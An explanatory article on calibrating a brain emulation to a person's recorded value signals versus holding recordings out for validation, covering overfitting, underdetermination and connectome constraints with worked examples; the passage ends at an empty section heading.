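# Calibrating a brain emulation to a person's recorded value signals, or holding them out for validation

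## What does it mean to calibrate a brain emulation to a person's value signals?

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to behave like a particular brain by reproducing its internal causal processes at a chosen level of detail. Nobody has built one of a human being. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides the work into recording the living brain's activity, mapping its structure after death, and running a computer model that uses both. The structural map leaves many of the model's numbers undetermined, and calibration means adjusting those numbers until the model's output matches recorded data.

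Some recordings of a living brain track how much the person values something on offer, such as a snack, a sum of money or a smile. Modellers could calibrate an emulation to these value signals by using them to set its unknown parameters. Or they could hold the signals out and later use them to check whether the finished emulation has the person's motivation, meaning what she is drawn to, what she avoids and what she will put effort into. If they use the same recordings for both purposes, the check is much weaker.

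### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "simulation" for a model that gives the same outputs as a brain when it receives the same inputs, whatever its internal workings. An emulation gives the same outputs because it implements the same internal dynamics. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can write convincing new entries in that person's style. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would most likely invent a plausible answer, because a diary holds far less information than its writer's brain. A true emulation would retrieve the memory trace or report that there was none.

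The same distinction applies to motives. A program trained on a woman's shopping history might predict her next purchase well but fail badly once she falls ill or loses her job, because her purchases are only an output of whatever makes her want things. An emulation is supposed to do better in new circumstances, but it isn't guaranteed to be accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum conditions for counting a model as an emulation, and add that meeting them does not make it faithful. A model can have the right parts and still be inaccurate because their settings are wrong.

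According to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, no validated working model of any brain exists yet, even for animals with a few hundred neurons. In the Allen Institute's May 2026 article *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, researchers estimate that human brain emulation is a few decades away and that full emulations of the larval zebrafish and fruit fly brains are three to eight years away.

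### What the wiring does not fix

Most synapse-level maps come from electron microscopes, which show which neurons connect to which. They show very little of the chemistry, such as which transmitter a neuron releases, which receptors sit at a synapse, and how many ion channels of each kind a cell has. That chemistry determines how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires. Anatomy helps somewhat, since synapse size predicts synaptic strength in at least one region of mouse cortex. Neuromodulation is harder to account for, because substances such as dopamine and serotonin change how whole populations of neurons respond, and their release varies from moment to moment. Most current models leave them out, which is a problem for studying motives.

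*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) describes a model of the fruit fly's visual system with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, built from the measured wiring of 64 cell types. The measured wiring left 734 parameters free: a time constant and a resting voltage for each cell type, and a synaptic strength for each pairing of types. The number was that low only because the researchers assumed that all cells of a type are alike.

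They set the 734 values by training the network to detect motion in video clips. They did this fifty times, producing networks with different parameters but similar performance on the task. They took the ten that performed best and compared their activity with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The ten networks' median prediction of whether a cell responds more to brightening or to darkening was correct for all 32 cell types where the answer was already known. This agreement was informative because they had not used any recordings of neural activity to set the parameters.

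Modellers would probably struggle to do this for a person's motives. Motion detection is a well-defined task that a fly's visual system is plausibly built for, but no comparable task has one woman's tastes as its solution. The missing values would therefore most naturally come from recordings of her own brain, but the recordings available for humans are worse than those for flies. Single-neuron recordings in people come only from clinical settings and cover tiny volumes of tissue. Functional MRI covers the whole brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues consider it too coarse to supply the detail that emulation needs, so they discuss it only briefly.

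### The signals that track value

Functional MRI measures the BOLD signal, a change in blood oxygen that follows neural activity indirectly and with a delay of seconds. Two regions appear repeatedly in studies of value: the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, and the ventral striatum, a cluster of cells deep beneath the cortex.

The evidence for these two regions is broad. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, pooled 206 fMRI studies with 3,857 participants that compared brain responses to things people valued more and less, such as money, drinks, pictures and social feedback. For each study, they marked every point in the brain within 10 millimetres of a reported peak of activity. They then calculated the percentage of studies in which each point was marked, and compared the resulting map with thousands of maps in which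 they had scattered the peaks at random.

Of the 200 studies that found activity rising with value somewhere in the brain, 145 found it in the striatum and 112 in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Of the 77 studies that found activity falling as value rose, only 22 found it in the striatum and 12 in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Activity in both regions rose with value when people were deciding and when they received the outcome, and for money as well as for rewards like food and drink. The anterior insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain, showed both rising and falling effects, perhaps because it responds to anything important, good or bad. An emulation that matched a person's insula might therefore capture what grabs her attention but not what she likes.

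The percentages measure how consistently studies report an effect in a given place, not how large the effect is, and the median study had only 17 participants. They are a good guide to where a value signal should appear in people generally, but they are much less useful for predicting how strong or steady it would be in any one person. Another worry is that the mixture of tasks could distort the list of regions, as Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) argued in *Economic value in the Brain*. They confined their own meta-analysis to auctions in which people state what they would pay.

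One of Bartra and colleagues' rules for selecting studies is directly relevant to calibration. They excluded any comparison in which the original researchers had inferred from the brain response itself that people valued something. Using those comparisons as evidence that the response tracks value would have been circular.

Electrode recordings, mostly from monkeys, give a finer picture. In *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) let monkeys choose between juices in varying amounts while recording from the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eyes. They inferred the juices' relative values from the choices. For example, a monkey that is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three of water values grape juice three times as highly. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of one particular juice offered.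 Others fired according to the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and a third group signalled only which juice it chose. The neurons' responses did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right.

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, reviewed the research that followed. Damage to the central part of this region disrupts value-based choice in monkeys, and people with orbitofrontal damage more often make inconsistent choices, preferring A to B, B to C and then C to A. These signals therefore seem to help produce choices, which makes them attractive both as calibration data and as tests. But the neurons adapt to the stakes, so the same range of firing rates covers small values in one setting and large values in another. Full adaptation seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials. A modeller therefore needs to know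 the context of a recording to infer a value from a firing rate. Imaging studies in people also often find the value signal nearer the midline than the monkey recordings do, for reasons that were still unclear in 2011.

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain supply another kind of value signal. In experiments on monkeys in the 1990s, many of them by the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz, an unexpected drop of juice set off a burst of firing. Once a light reliably preceded the juice, the burst came at the light and the juice had little effect. If the juice then failed to arrive, firing dipped below its usual rate. The usual interpretation is that these cells signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. To match their signals, an emulation therefore needs the person's expectations as well as their preferences. Researchers dispute how far any of these signals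 measures motivation, as opposed to attention, learning or enjoyment.

### One turn of the calibration loop

A simulated neuron has a voltage and fires spikes, while a scanner measures blood oxygen. Comparing the two requires a forward model, which converts simulated neural activity into the signal a scanner or electrode would record.

Take an invented case. Some time before her death a woman lay in a scanner and looked at pictures of sixty snacks, and the modellers have her BOLD response to each one in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. They begin with a guess at the free parameters, present the same sixty pictures to the emulation, and pass its activity through the forward model. For chocolate, her real response was a rise of 0.8 per cent. The emulation gives 0.3. They take the difference for every snack, square it and add up the results. If $\theta$ stands for the free parameters, $y_i$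 for her recorded response to snack $i$, and $\hat{y}_i(\theta)$ for the emulation's response, the total mismatch is

$$E(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{60} \left(y_i - \hat{y}_i(\theta)\right)^2$$

Next they change $\theta$ in a way that should reduce $E$, and run everything again. They stop when $E$ hardly falls any more, or when it is no larger than the variation her own brain would show if she saw the same pictures twice.

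Modellers long made the adjustments by hand, through trial and error. Later they turned to genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate settings, keep the best and recombine them. Newer simulators let them calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the mismatch, then adjust all the parameters at once to reduce it, much as engineers train artificial neural networks.

The procedure is the same whatever the reason for the weak response to chocolate. Strengthening the inputs that carry hunger, making the prefrontal neurons more excitable, or changing the forward model's assumed link between firing and blood flow might each close the gap. These changes could reduce the mismatch for chocolate equally, yet the resulting emulations would want different things after a large meal.

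Validation means testing whether a model is accurate enough for a stated purpose, using evidence that could have shown it was not. The purpose matters because a model that predicts scanner signals well enough for a study of blood flow may be useless for judging what someone wants. Held-out recordings are kept out of every step of building and calibrating the model, and used only to test the finished version. In the snack example, the modellers might calibrate on forty of the responses and hold out the other twenty. If they look at those twenty while deciding how detailed the model's neurons should be, the responses are no longer held out, even though the model was never calibrated on them.

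### Two documents on fitting and testing

Zanichelli and colleagues write that neural recordings constrain an emulation's parameters, and that "the same recordings" then provide the benchmarks it must match. Later in the same introduction, they describe evaluation differently. Modellers test the network against held-out neural activity and place it in a simulated or robotic body to compare its behaviour with the original's.

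Suppose a team records a woman's value signals for sixty snacks, calibrates an emulation of her brain on all sixty, and then reports a close match. The match shows that the optimisation worked and that the model was flexible enough to produce those responses. An emulation without the woman's motives could also match, since the team kept adjusting it until the numbers agreed. A failure would still be informative, because a model that cannot reproduce its own calibration data has something wrong with it. If the team had instead calibrated on forty responses and held out the other twenty, the emulation could have got those twenty wrong, so success on them would be some evidence that it has her motives. The strength of that evidence would depend on how closely the twenty resemble the forty.

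The passages can be reconciled if "the same recordings" is read charitably to mean one body of data that modellers divide before they start. Zanichelli and colleagues do not say this explicitly, but the rest of their report supports this reading. They describe ZAPBench as among the most advanced benchmarks. In it, a model receives 10 seconds of a larval zebrafish's brain activity and must predict the next 30. They also call for tests that go beyond predicting activity, including tests of responses to deliberate perturbations. They say they do not address the preservation of personality, so it would be unfair to treat one loosely worded sentence as their method for checking someone's motives.

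Still, the habit that the sentence describes is easy to fall into, and it is a serious problem when the brain is a person's. Mapping a brain at the level of synapses destroys it. A laboratory that has used up its recordings of one mouse can record from another, but nobody can record more of this woman's value signals after she dies. If the modellers calibrate on all the recordings, they will have none left for a test.

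In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025), who both work at Carboncopies, define fidelity as how closely the emulation's behaviour matches the original person's. They propose to measure it with a large battery of tests. Some examine the statistics of neural firing, while others are psychological tests of maze solving, memory for sequences, card sorting and recall of personal memories. Developers could then optimize their models for the highest fidelity that a given budget allows. But Linssen and Koene also write that a test metric should measure how closely the model matches the original, "rather than being itself a score to improve". For example, if the person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too.

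As written, the two statements are compatible, because the warning is about raw scores. An emulation that reads better than its dyslexic original is a worse copy, and developers who optimize for fidelity would score it lower. The same applies to motives, since a stronger value signal doesn't make an emulation better. If a man's striatum barely responded to winning money, a faithful emulation's simulated striatum should barely respond either, and a compulsive gambler's emulation should still feel the urge to gamble.

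But correspondence is also a score that developers can optimize. Imagine that a company builds ten variants of one person's emulation, differing in the time step of the simulation and the detail of the neurons. It gives each a battery of tests on what the person would pay for various goods and how hard he would work for them, then sells the variant that agrees best with his own answers. Even though the company never ran an optimiser on the battery, it selected its product by the results, and part of the winner's lead may be luck. The same battery can no longer serve as an independent check on whether his motivation survived. Linssen and Koene want tests to guide these design decisions, which is reasonable, since something has to. But to check motivation, developers must also keep some tests out of the design process altogether, a rule that neither of their statements supplies. There may be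 few suitable tests to hold out, because most of the ones they list measure what a person can do rather than what he wants.

Linssen and Koene also point out that a person's needs, desires and goals might reasonably shift after uploading, because life without a biological body is so different. A mismatch on a test of motivation could then mean either that the modellers set the parameters wrongly, or that they set them correctly and the emulated person has since changed. Linssen and Koene suggest running a first battery of tests immediately after the upload, under defined conditions, before such changes build up. That would help to separate the two explanations, provided that nobody had already tuned the emulation to the answers.

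## Why does a match to the fitted signals say so little?

In the snack example, a close match to all sixty calibration responses shows little about the woman's motives, for two reasons. The first is overfitting. Calibration matches the noise in the recordings as well as her real responses, so the agreement looks better than it would on new data. Collecting more recordings reduces overfitting. The second is underdetermination, which means that several parameter settings match all the calibration data but differ elsewhere. More recordings of the same kind don't fix this.

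### Matching the noise

If the woman sees the same picture of chocolate ten times, the scanner will give ten different numbers, even if she likes chocolate equally well each time. This noise has variance $s^2$. The average of the ten numbers is the single guess that minimises the squared error over them. It is still slightly wrong because the noise doesn't cancel exactly, and its expected squared error is $s^2/10$. An eleventh response would differ from the average because of both that error and its own noise, so its expected squared distance from the average is $s^2(1 + 1/10)$. For the original ten, the distance is only $s^2(1 - 1/10)$, because each of them moved the average towards itself.

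More complicated models behave in the same way. Suppose the modellers predict her response to each picture from a weighted sum of features, such as sweetness and portion size, plus a constant. They choose the weights by least squares. With $p$ coefficients (the weights and the constant), $n$ trials and independent noise of variance $s^2$, the expected squared errors per trial are

$$\text{fitted trials: } s^2\left(1 - \frac{p}{n}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{fresh trials: } s^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n}\right)$$

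These formulas assume that her true responses do follow such a sum, and that the fresh trials show the same pictures again.

They come from treating the noise on $n$ trials as a random arrow in $n$-dimensional space. By varying its $p$ coefficients, the model can reach every point in a $p$-dimensional slice of that space. Least squares absorbs the part of the arrow that lies in the slice, on average a share $p/n$ of its squared length. The error on the fitted trials leaves out that share. The error on fresh trials includes it, because the absorbed noise distorts the predictions, and adds the fresh trials' own noise. If the fresh trials used new pictures, their error would usually be somewhat larger still.

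Now suppose that there is nothing to find. The modellers have picked a patch of brain that doesn't respond to snacks at all, and its 100 recorded responses are pure noise. They fit 24 weights and a constant, so $p = 25$. The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the responses that the model accounts for. For pure noise its expected value is

$$\frac{p-1}{n-1} = \frac{24}{99} \approx 0.24$$

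which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49 between the model's outputs and the recordings. That could easily pass for a modest but real value signal. It isn't a freak result either: if the noise follows a bell curve, roughly two thirds of such data sets would give an $R^2$ between 0.18 and 0.30. On fresh trials the expected correlation is zero. The expected squared error there is $1.25s^2$, compared with $0.75s^2$ on the fitted trials, and the modellers would do better to ignore the pictures and guess the average response every time.

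With 2,500 trials instead of 100, the expected $R^2$ for pure noise falls below 0.01, so enough data can solve this problem. But it is harder to get enough data for an emulation than for a regression. A linear model can match every trial exactly once it has as many independent coefficients as there are trials. Even the simplified model of the fly's visual system had 734 free parameters, while the woman has supplied sixty responses.

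Counting parameters is only a rough guide to an emulation's flexibility, though, because many of the parameters may barely affect the value signal, and the emulation's wiring may make some patterns of response impossible. A rigid model with a thousand parameters can be harder to overfit than a very flexible one with ten. Judging a match therefore requires knowing what other signals the model could have fitted.

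### Could the emulation have failed?

The psychologists Roberts and Pashler made this point about their own field in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000). They wrote that theories with free parameters often gain credence by fitting data closely, and that this is a mistake. A good fit does not show how much the theory cannot fit, how firmly the data rule out what it cannot fit, or whether it could have fitted any plausible result. Readers need to know all three to decide how much the fit should raise their belief in the theory.

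For a match to support the emulation, the modellers would first have to find patterns of sixty responses that it could not produce under any parameter setting. They would then need measurements of the woman's responses precise enough to rule those patterns out. Some of those patterns should also be ones that another person might well have had. If the emulation were only unable to produce responses ten times larger than any human brain has shown, matching hers would not support it. *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* (Vanpaemel, 2020) summarises the requirement as surviving a strong test, one that the theory might plausibly have failed.

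Modellers could test this by calibrating the emulation to the wrong data. They might shuffle the woman's responses, so that chocolate gets the number recorded for crackers, and recalibrate. If the mismatch falls just as low, the original match was worthless as evidence. They could also use her neighbour's responses to the same sixty pictures. If an emulation built on her brain map can easily be tuned to her neighbour's tastes, its match to her own responses probably comes from the tuning, which would make it poor evidence that the map preserved anything of her tastes.

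Statisticians can also recover some evidence from the calibration data by penalising a model for its flexibility, for example with Bayesian methods. Holding out twenty of the sixty responses is simpler, and it exposes overfitting because fitting the noise in the other forty does not help the emulation predict them. But all sixty came from the same scanner session, so a model that predicts the twenty very well could still be wrong about her in other circumstances.

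### Hunger that the recordings never contained

Let the value that the woman puts on a food be

$$\text{value} = \text{taste} + g \times \text{hunger}$$

where hunger is 0 when she has just eaten and 1 when she has missed a meal. The number $g$ measures how much hunger adds to the appeal of food. Every recording took place after lunch, so hunger was 0 in all of them. The modellers build two emulations, one with $g = 0$ and one with $g = 2$. Both match every recording perfectly, even if there is no noise at all.

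Each emulation then chooses between a snack with a taste of 2 and a film worth 3 regardless of hunger.

| | Value of snack when sated | Choice when sated | Value of snack when hungry | Choice when hungry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g = 0$ | 2 | film | 2 | film |
| $g = 2$ | 2 | film | 4 | snack |

The two emulations make the same choices after lunch, but after a missed meal only the one with $g = 2$ leaves the film and takes the snack. At most one of them has the woman's motivation, and the recordings provide no evidence for one over the other.

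A thousand more recordings after lunch would not help the modellers determine $g$, because $g$ is multiplied by zero in all of them and changing it leaves the total mismatch $E$ the same. An optimiser that follows the slope of $E$ will therefore keep $g$ at its starting value. The finished emulation's appetite would be a default that a programmer chose, and nothing in the calibration report would draw attention to it. Holding out some after-lunch recordings would not expose the problem, since both emulations would predict those perfectly too.

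The recordings gradually provide more information about $g$ as her hunger varies more. Suppose she was sometimes slightly hungry, and the noise in each recording has a standard deviation of 1 on the scale of the table. If hunger varies independently of taste, the standard error of $g$ after $n$ recordings is about $1/(\sqrt{n} \times \text{the standard deviation of hunger})$. To get it down to 0.5, enough to tell 0 from 2 fairly reliably, the modellers need 16 recordings if hunger has a standard deviation of 0.5, but 1,600 if the standard deviation is 0.05. They would therefore learn far more about $g$ from a few sessions on an empty stomach than from months of sessions after lunch.

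Varying her hunger would still not isolate its effect if something else always varied with it. If she was hungry only in the morning, when she was also tired, an emulation in which hunger raises the value of food could match the recordings as well as one in which tiredness does. The two would differ in how much they value food late at night after a big dinner, when she is tired but not hungry.

### Why passive recordings leave the gain open

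The hunger example has a general form. Whenever an unknown parameter affects the brain only by multiplying some input, and that input was zero in every recording, the recordings contain no information about the parameter. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, studied this in a system whose state $x$ changes according to

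$$dx_t = \left[-(a x_t^3 - c x_t - d) + b u_t\right] dt + \sigma\, dW_t$$

$x$ is like the position of a ball in a landscape with two valleys. The parameter $a$ keeps the ball from rolling away, $c$ sets how deep and how far apart the valleys are, and $d$ makes one deeper than the other. The last term is random jostling of size $\sigma$. An outside input $u$ tilts the landscape, and the gain $b$ sets how strongly.

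A passive recording is one made with $u = 0$, so the product $bu$ is zero and $b$ drops out of the equation. Two systems that differ only in their gain therefore produce passive recordings with exactly the same statistics, and no analysis of those recordings alone can tell the systems apart.

They can behave very differently once there is an input. Take $a = c = 1$ and $d = 0$, which puts the valleys at $-1$ and $1$. A steady input removes the left-hand valley when $bu$ exceeds about 0.385. García Alanis and colleagues let the gain $b$ vary between 0.60 and 1.45, so the required input ranges from about 0.64 at the lowest gain to about 0.27 at the highest. An input of 0.4 would send the ball with the highest gain rolling into the other valley, while the ball with the lowest gain would stay put unless the jostling knocked it over the barrier.

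They then asked whether knowledge of many other systems could make up for scarce data on a new one. They generated 60 systems with different parameters and trained two identical neural networks to predict how fast a system's state changes. They trained one network only on passive trajectories and the other on trajectories with random pulses of input. They then took 20 systems not used in training. For each system, they froze the network and adjusted only three numbers, which represented what was particular to that system, using between 2 and 100 calibration points. Where possible, about half of the points came from periods with substantial input. For comparison, they fitted an equation of the correct form to each new system from scratch.

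The test was a pulse stronger than any in the new system's calibration data, though within the range that the pulse-trained network was trained on in other systems. That network's advantage was clearest with two to five calibration points. With two points, it recovered a landscape with two valleys in 18 of the 20 systems. The passively trained network did so in 11, and the equation fitted from scratch in none. By eight points, the equation had caught up on the main measures of response to the pulse. The passively trained network still gave the wrong number of valleys in 3 of the 20 systems after 100 points.

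In the system that García Alanis and colleagues examined in detail, the passively trained network predicted almost the same motion with the pulse as without it. It correctly predicted that the state would cross to the other valley, but it got the timing wrong and also predicted crossings for pulses too weak to cause them. The network would have passed a test that recorded only whether the state had crossed.

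The pulses had shown the network the effect of input and had also pushed the state into the rarely visited region between the valleys. García Alanis and colleagues trained further networks to separate these two benefits. With two calibration points, the average error in the predicted motion was 3.12 for networks trained on the rarely visited region without any input, 1.61 for networks trained on varied inputs only in familiar regions, and 0.62 for networks trained on both.

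These numbers come from a very easy version of the problem. The system has one dimension, whereas a brain has a vast number. The networks received its state without a scanner in between, along with the exact rate of change at each point, which a real modeller would have to estimate from noisy data. The size of the random disturbances was known, and the number of adjustable values matched the number of parameters that varied between systems. García Alanis and colleagues treat the results as support for a principle of evaluation, not as an estimate of the gain with real brains. The argument that passive data cannot reveal $b$ needs no simulation, because it follows from the equation.

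The simulation suggests a partial remedy for the woman with the snacks. Modellers could study how hunger changes many other people's value signals, then use a few recordings of her when hungry to estimate where she falls among them. Without those recordings, they would have to assume she has a typical person's appetite. Connectivity measured at rest may offer indirect clues. García Alanis and colleagues cite earlier work in which it explained some of the differences in how strongly brain regions responded to electrical stimulation. But they regard that as an added assumption about how rest relates to response, and the earlier work concerned differences between regions, not one individual's gain.

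### Many circuits with the same rhythm

In the hunger example, an input was missing. Parameters can also remain undetermined in a fully active circuit, because changes in some compensate for changes in others. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, showed how extensive this compensation can be in a small circuit that drives a rhythm in the lobster's stomach. Three kinds of neuron in the circuit repeatedly fire bursts in a fixed order.

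They modelled the circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from no connection at all to one strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage in place. Each neuron came in five or six versions with different mixtures of ion channels. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations. They also measured 15 features of the rhythm in recordings from 99 lobsters, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. They kept the 452,516 simulated circuits (2.2 per cent) that fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on every feature.

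The 15 criteria therefore excluded almost 98 per cent of the circuits, which makes them a demanding test by Roberts and Pashler's standard. Yet they hardly narrowed the individual parameters. All 150 combinations of neuron versions remained among the successful circuits, and six of the seven synapses still covered the full range of strengths. The seventh, between two of the neurons, was almost always weak in successful circuits, as it is in real lobsters. Prinz and colleagues then chose three successful circuits and found 534, 633 and 207 others that matched them to within 10 per cent on all 15 features. Most synapses still varied over the whole range.

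In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether searching a large database of models is an adequate way to conclude that real lobsters differ this much. If lobsters of one species all have nearly the same synapses, modellers could fill in missing values with measurements from other lobsters. But whatever real lobsters are like, the simulation implies that calibrating a model of a particular lobster from its rhythm alone would leave hundreds of thousands of candidates.

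The differences between the candidates matter once conditions change. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability in the Balance* reports that real circuits of this type that produce the same rhythm under normal conditions break down in different ways at extreme temperatures. Prinz and colleagues noted that many of their successful circuits might be ruled out if each also had to work properly under the chemicals that modulate the rhythm in a living animal. The equivalent for a person's value signals would be to require one set of parameters to match her responses when she is hungry, ill, drunk or in love.

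### Recording only some of the neurons

A match to the fitted signals is even weaker evidence when the recordings cover only part of the circuit, as they always will in a person. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* by simulating networks whose workings they knew, recording a few of the neurons, and fitting a model to those recordings.

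They began with two networks that keep a running total of an incoming signal. One is a line attractor, whose activity sustains itself and can rest at any point along a line, so it stays roughly where the input has pushed it. The other is a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity triggers the next. It retains an input only while the signal is travelling along the chain.

Qian and colleagues recorded 5 per cent of the neurons in each network and fitted both sets of recordings with a standard method, which assumes that a few underlying variables drive all the activity. The fits were excellent, and both fitted models were line attractors. A conventional test for a line attractor is positive when a model's slowest timescale is more than twice the next slowest. In both models it was more than 64 times the next slowest. This result was wrong for the chain, because its real dynamics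 contain no such timescale.

The error arises because a chain needs many steps to hold a memory for long, and a fitted model with only five underlying variables has too few to represent them. It can reproduce a long memory only through activity that sustains itself. The method therefore errs mostly in one direction. It correctly recognised the true line attractor, but wrongly found one in the chain as well. Qian and colleagues found related errors in nonlinear networks, including resting states and repeating cycles that the original networks did not have.

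This kind of mistake could distort an emulated person's motives. Researchers have used models fitted in this way to propose that line attractors accumulate internal drives and rewards. If a man's anger fades after a few minutes because the activity behind it reaches the end of a chain, an emulation that used a line attractor instead might reproduce the first minute perfectly but then stay angry until something else intervened.

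Sometimes the fitted mechanism is right. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* based its conclusion on a model fitted to recordings from mice, and acknowledged that a definitive test would require perturbing the neurons. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) later supplied evidence from such perturbations in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, but until then a good fit was compatible with either mechanism.

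*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) concludes that even for a single cell, recovering the hidden states "does not certify mechanism", in the words of its title. It examined models trained on the current and voltage of a simulated neuron that follows the classic equations for the nerve impulse.

### Loose parameters can still give firm predictions

Calibration may still be useful even if the data never determine the parameters. Modellers of living systems often make good predictions without knowing their parameters, and *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) explains why.

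Their main example is a model of how rat cells respond to growth factors, with 48 parameters fitted to 68 data points from 14 experiments. After the fit, every parameter remained uncertain by a factor of more than 50. Yet the model predicted within a narrow range how the activity of one protein would change over time when an experimenter blocked part of the signalling pathway. Experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about interventions.

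This is possible because the behaviour of such models depends on combinations of parameters. Suppose a value neuron's response to hunger depends on the strength of its hunger input multiplied by the neuron's excitability, and nothing else depends on either. A strength of 1 and an excitability of 6 would then give the same response as a strength of 3 and an excitability of 2. Recordings of a hungry person would fix the product at 6 but leave both factors almost unknown. Any prediction that uses only the product would still be accurate.

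Gutenkunst and colleagues call parameter combinations "stiff" if they strongly affect a model's behaviour and "sloppy" if they hardly affect it. They examined 17 published models, covering body clocks, cell division, metabolism and signalling, and found the same pattern in all of them. The region of parameter settings that give nearly the same behaviour can be drawn as an ellipsoid, whose longest axis was more than 1,000 times its shortest in every model but one. A joint fit to many experiments constrains the stiff combinations but leaves the sloppy ones uncertain.

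They also compared the joint fit with measuring the parameters one by one. The prediction about the blocked pathway depended on 24 of the 48 parameters. To predict it as precisely as the joint fit did, experimenters would have had to measure each of the 24 to within about 25 per cent. Leaving any one of about 18 of them poorly known could ruin the prediction. This is a good argument for calibrating a brain emulation on recordings of the whole system in action, as well as reading synapse sizes off a map. A later model, in *Bayesian modeling reveals metabolite‐dependent ultrasensitivity in the cyanobacterial circadian clock*, also gave useful predictions even though some of its parameters remained uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

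The reply works when the prediction depends on the same stiff combinations that the calibration data fixed. It fails in the example of the missed lunch, because $g$ is completely sloppy for recordings made after lunch, where changing it has no effect, but decides what the woman chooses on an empty stomach. So the modellers could make firm predictions about her choices after lunch, but not about her choices when she hasn't eaten.

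Gutenkunst and colleagues have a method that would reveal this. They draw many sets of parameters that all match the data and see how far the predictions spread, because they put little trust in a prediction from the single best set. If the modellers built a hundred emulations in this way, with $g$ anywhere between 0 and 2, all hundred would choose the film after lunch, but about half would take the snack when hungry. The modellers would learn from this disagreement that they needed recordings of her when hungry, whereas a company that built only one emulation would see no disagreement.

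Gutenkunst and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the method: a model can fit and predict successfully while being wrong in significant ways, for example by using one pathway to do what two do in reality. Suppose the modellers had left hunger out of the equation and written value = taste. All hundred emulations would then choose the film in every condition. This agreement would look like certainty, but all of them would be wrong if the woman's real $g$ is 2.

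### What a wiring diagram adds

Prinz and colleagues treated every synaptic strength as unknown, and Qian and colleagues fitted their models without a map of the original's wiring. An emulation would start with a map of the person's synapses, which should rule out many false mechanisms. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) investigates how many would remain.

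They also trained one network to imitate another. The original stood for a brain whose connectome, its complete wiring diagram, is available. The imitator was given the original's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input and how active it is without any. They adjusted those properties until the imitator matched the activity of a sample of the original's neurons. Two of the originals used real fruit fly connectomes, one of a larval circuit for movement and one of the adult circuit that tracks which way the head is pointing.

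Recording a small number of neurons was enough to infer the activity of the unrecorded ones well above chance, but the inference failed without the wiring. The number of neurons that had to be recorded depended on how many independent patterns the network's activity contained, not on the size of the network, which is encouraging for emulating a brain with billions of neurons. The theory also estimates which neurons experimenters should record first.

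*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulated zebrafish. A model given no wiring information relied on activity circulating within one group of neurons, but in the simulated fish that group depended on input from another. A model given information about which neurons in the two groups were connected, but not how strongly, recovered both the direction of their influence and the pattern of its strengths.

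How much the wiring can predict by itself depends on the property being predicted. Lappalainen and colleagues trained networks of the fly visual system to detect motion, and also built versions with the full connectome but random values for everything else. The random versions accurately predicted whether each cell type prefers brightening or darkening, but were poor at predicting which direction of motion a cell responds to. The trained model's success on brightening and darkening is therefore mainly evidence about the wiring, and only weak evidence that its 734 trained parameters were right.

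Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result applies when modellers have an accurate connectome, recordings of individual neurons, and a reasonable model of what a neuron does with its input. They had to infer the neurons' properties, but their model was otherwise the same kind of network as the original. For a person, the recordings are the obvious obstacle, because surgeons place electrodes where a patient's illness requires them, which may be far from the neurons that modellers would choose based on the theory.

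Even ideal recordings help only if the neurons do something informative while they are being recorded. A connectome of the woman's brain might show a pathway from cells that detect low blood sugar to the cells that signal the value of food, which would make $g = 0$ an unlikely setting. But if the pathway was silent after lunch, recordings made then would not reveal how strongly its cells respond when active. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes the same difficulty in networks with fixed wiring. Neurons with very different internal properties can behave alike in isolation, then respond in highly variable ways to an identical disturbance. Hunger may also increase the number of neurons that need to be recorded, if it adds new patterns of activity. A sample large enough to reconstruct her brain after lunch might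 then be too small to reconstruct it when she is hungry.

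## What have simulations of brain circuits been fitted to, and what was left to test them?

Teams that simulate parts of rat, mouse and fly brains already have to divide their data between fitting and testing, though they aren't modeling a person's motives. They have divided it in very different ways, and two of the largest projects used some of their test data to choose or adjust the model.

### Blue Brain's rule against refitting

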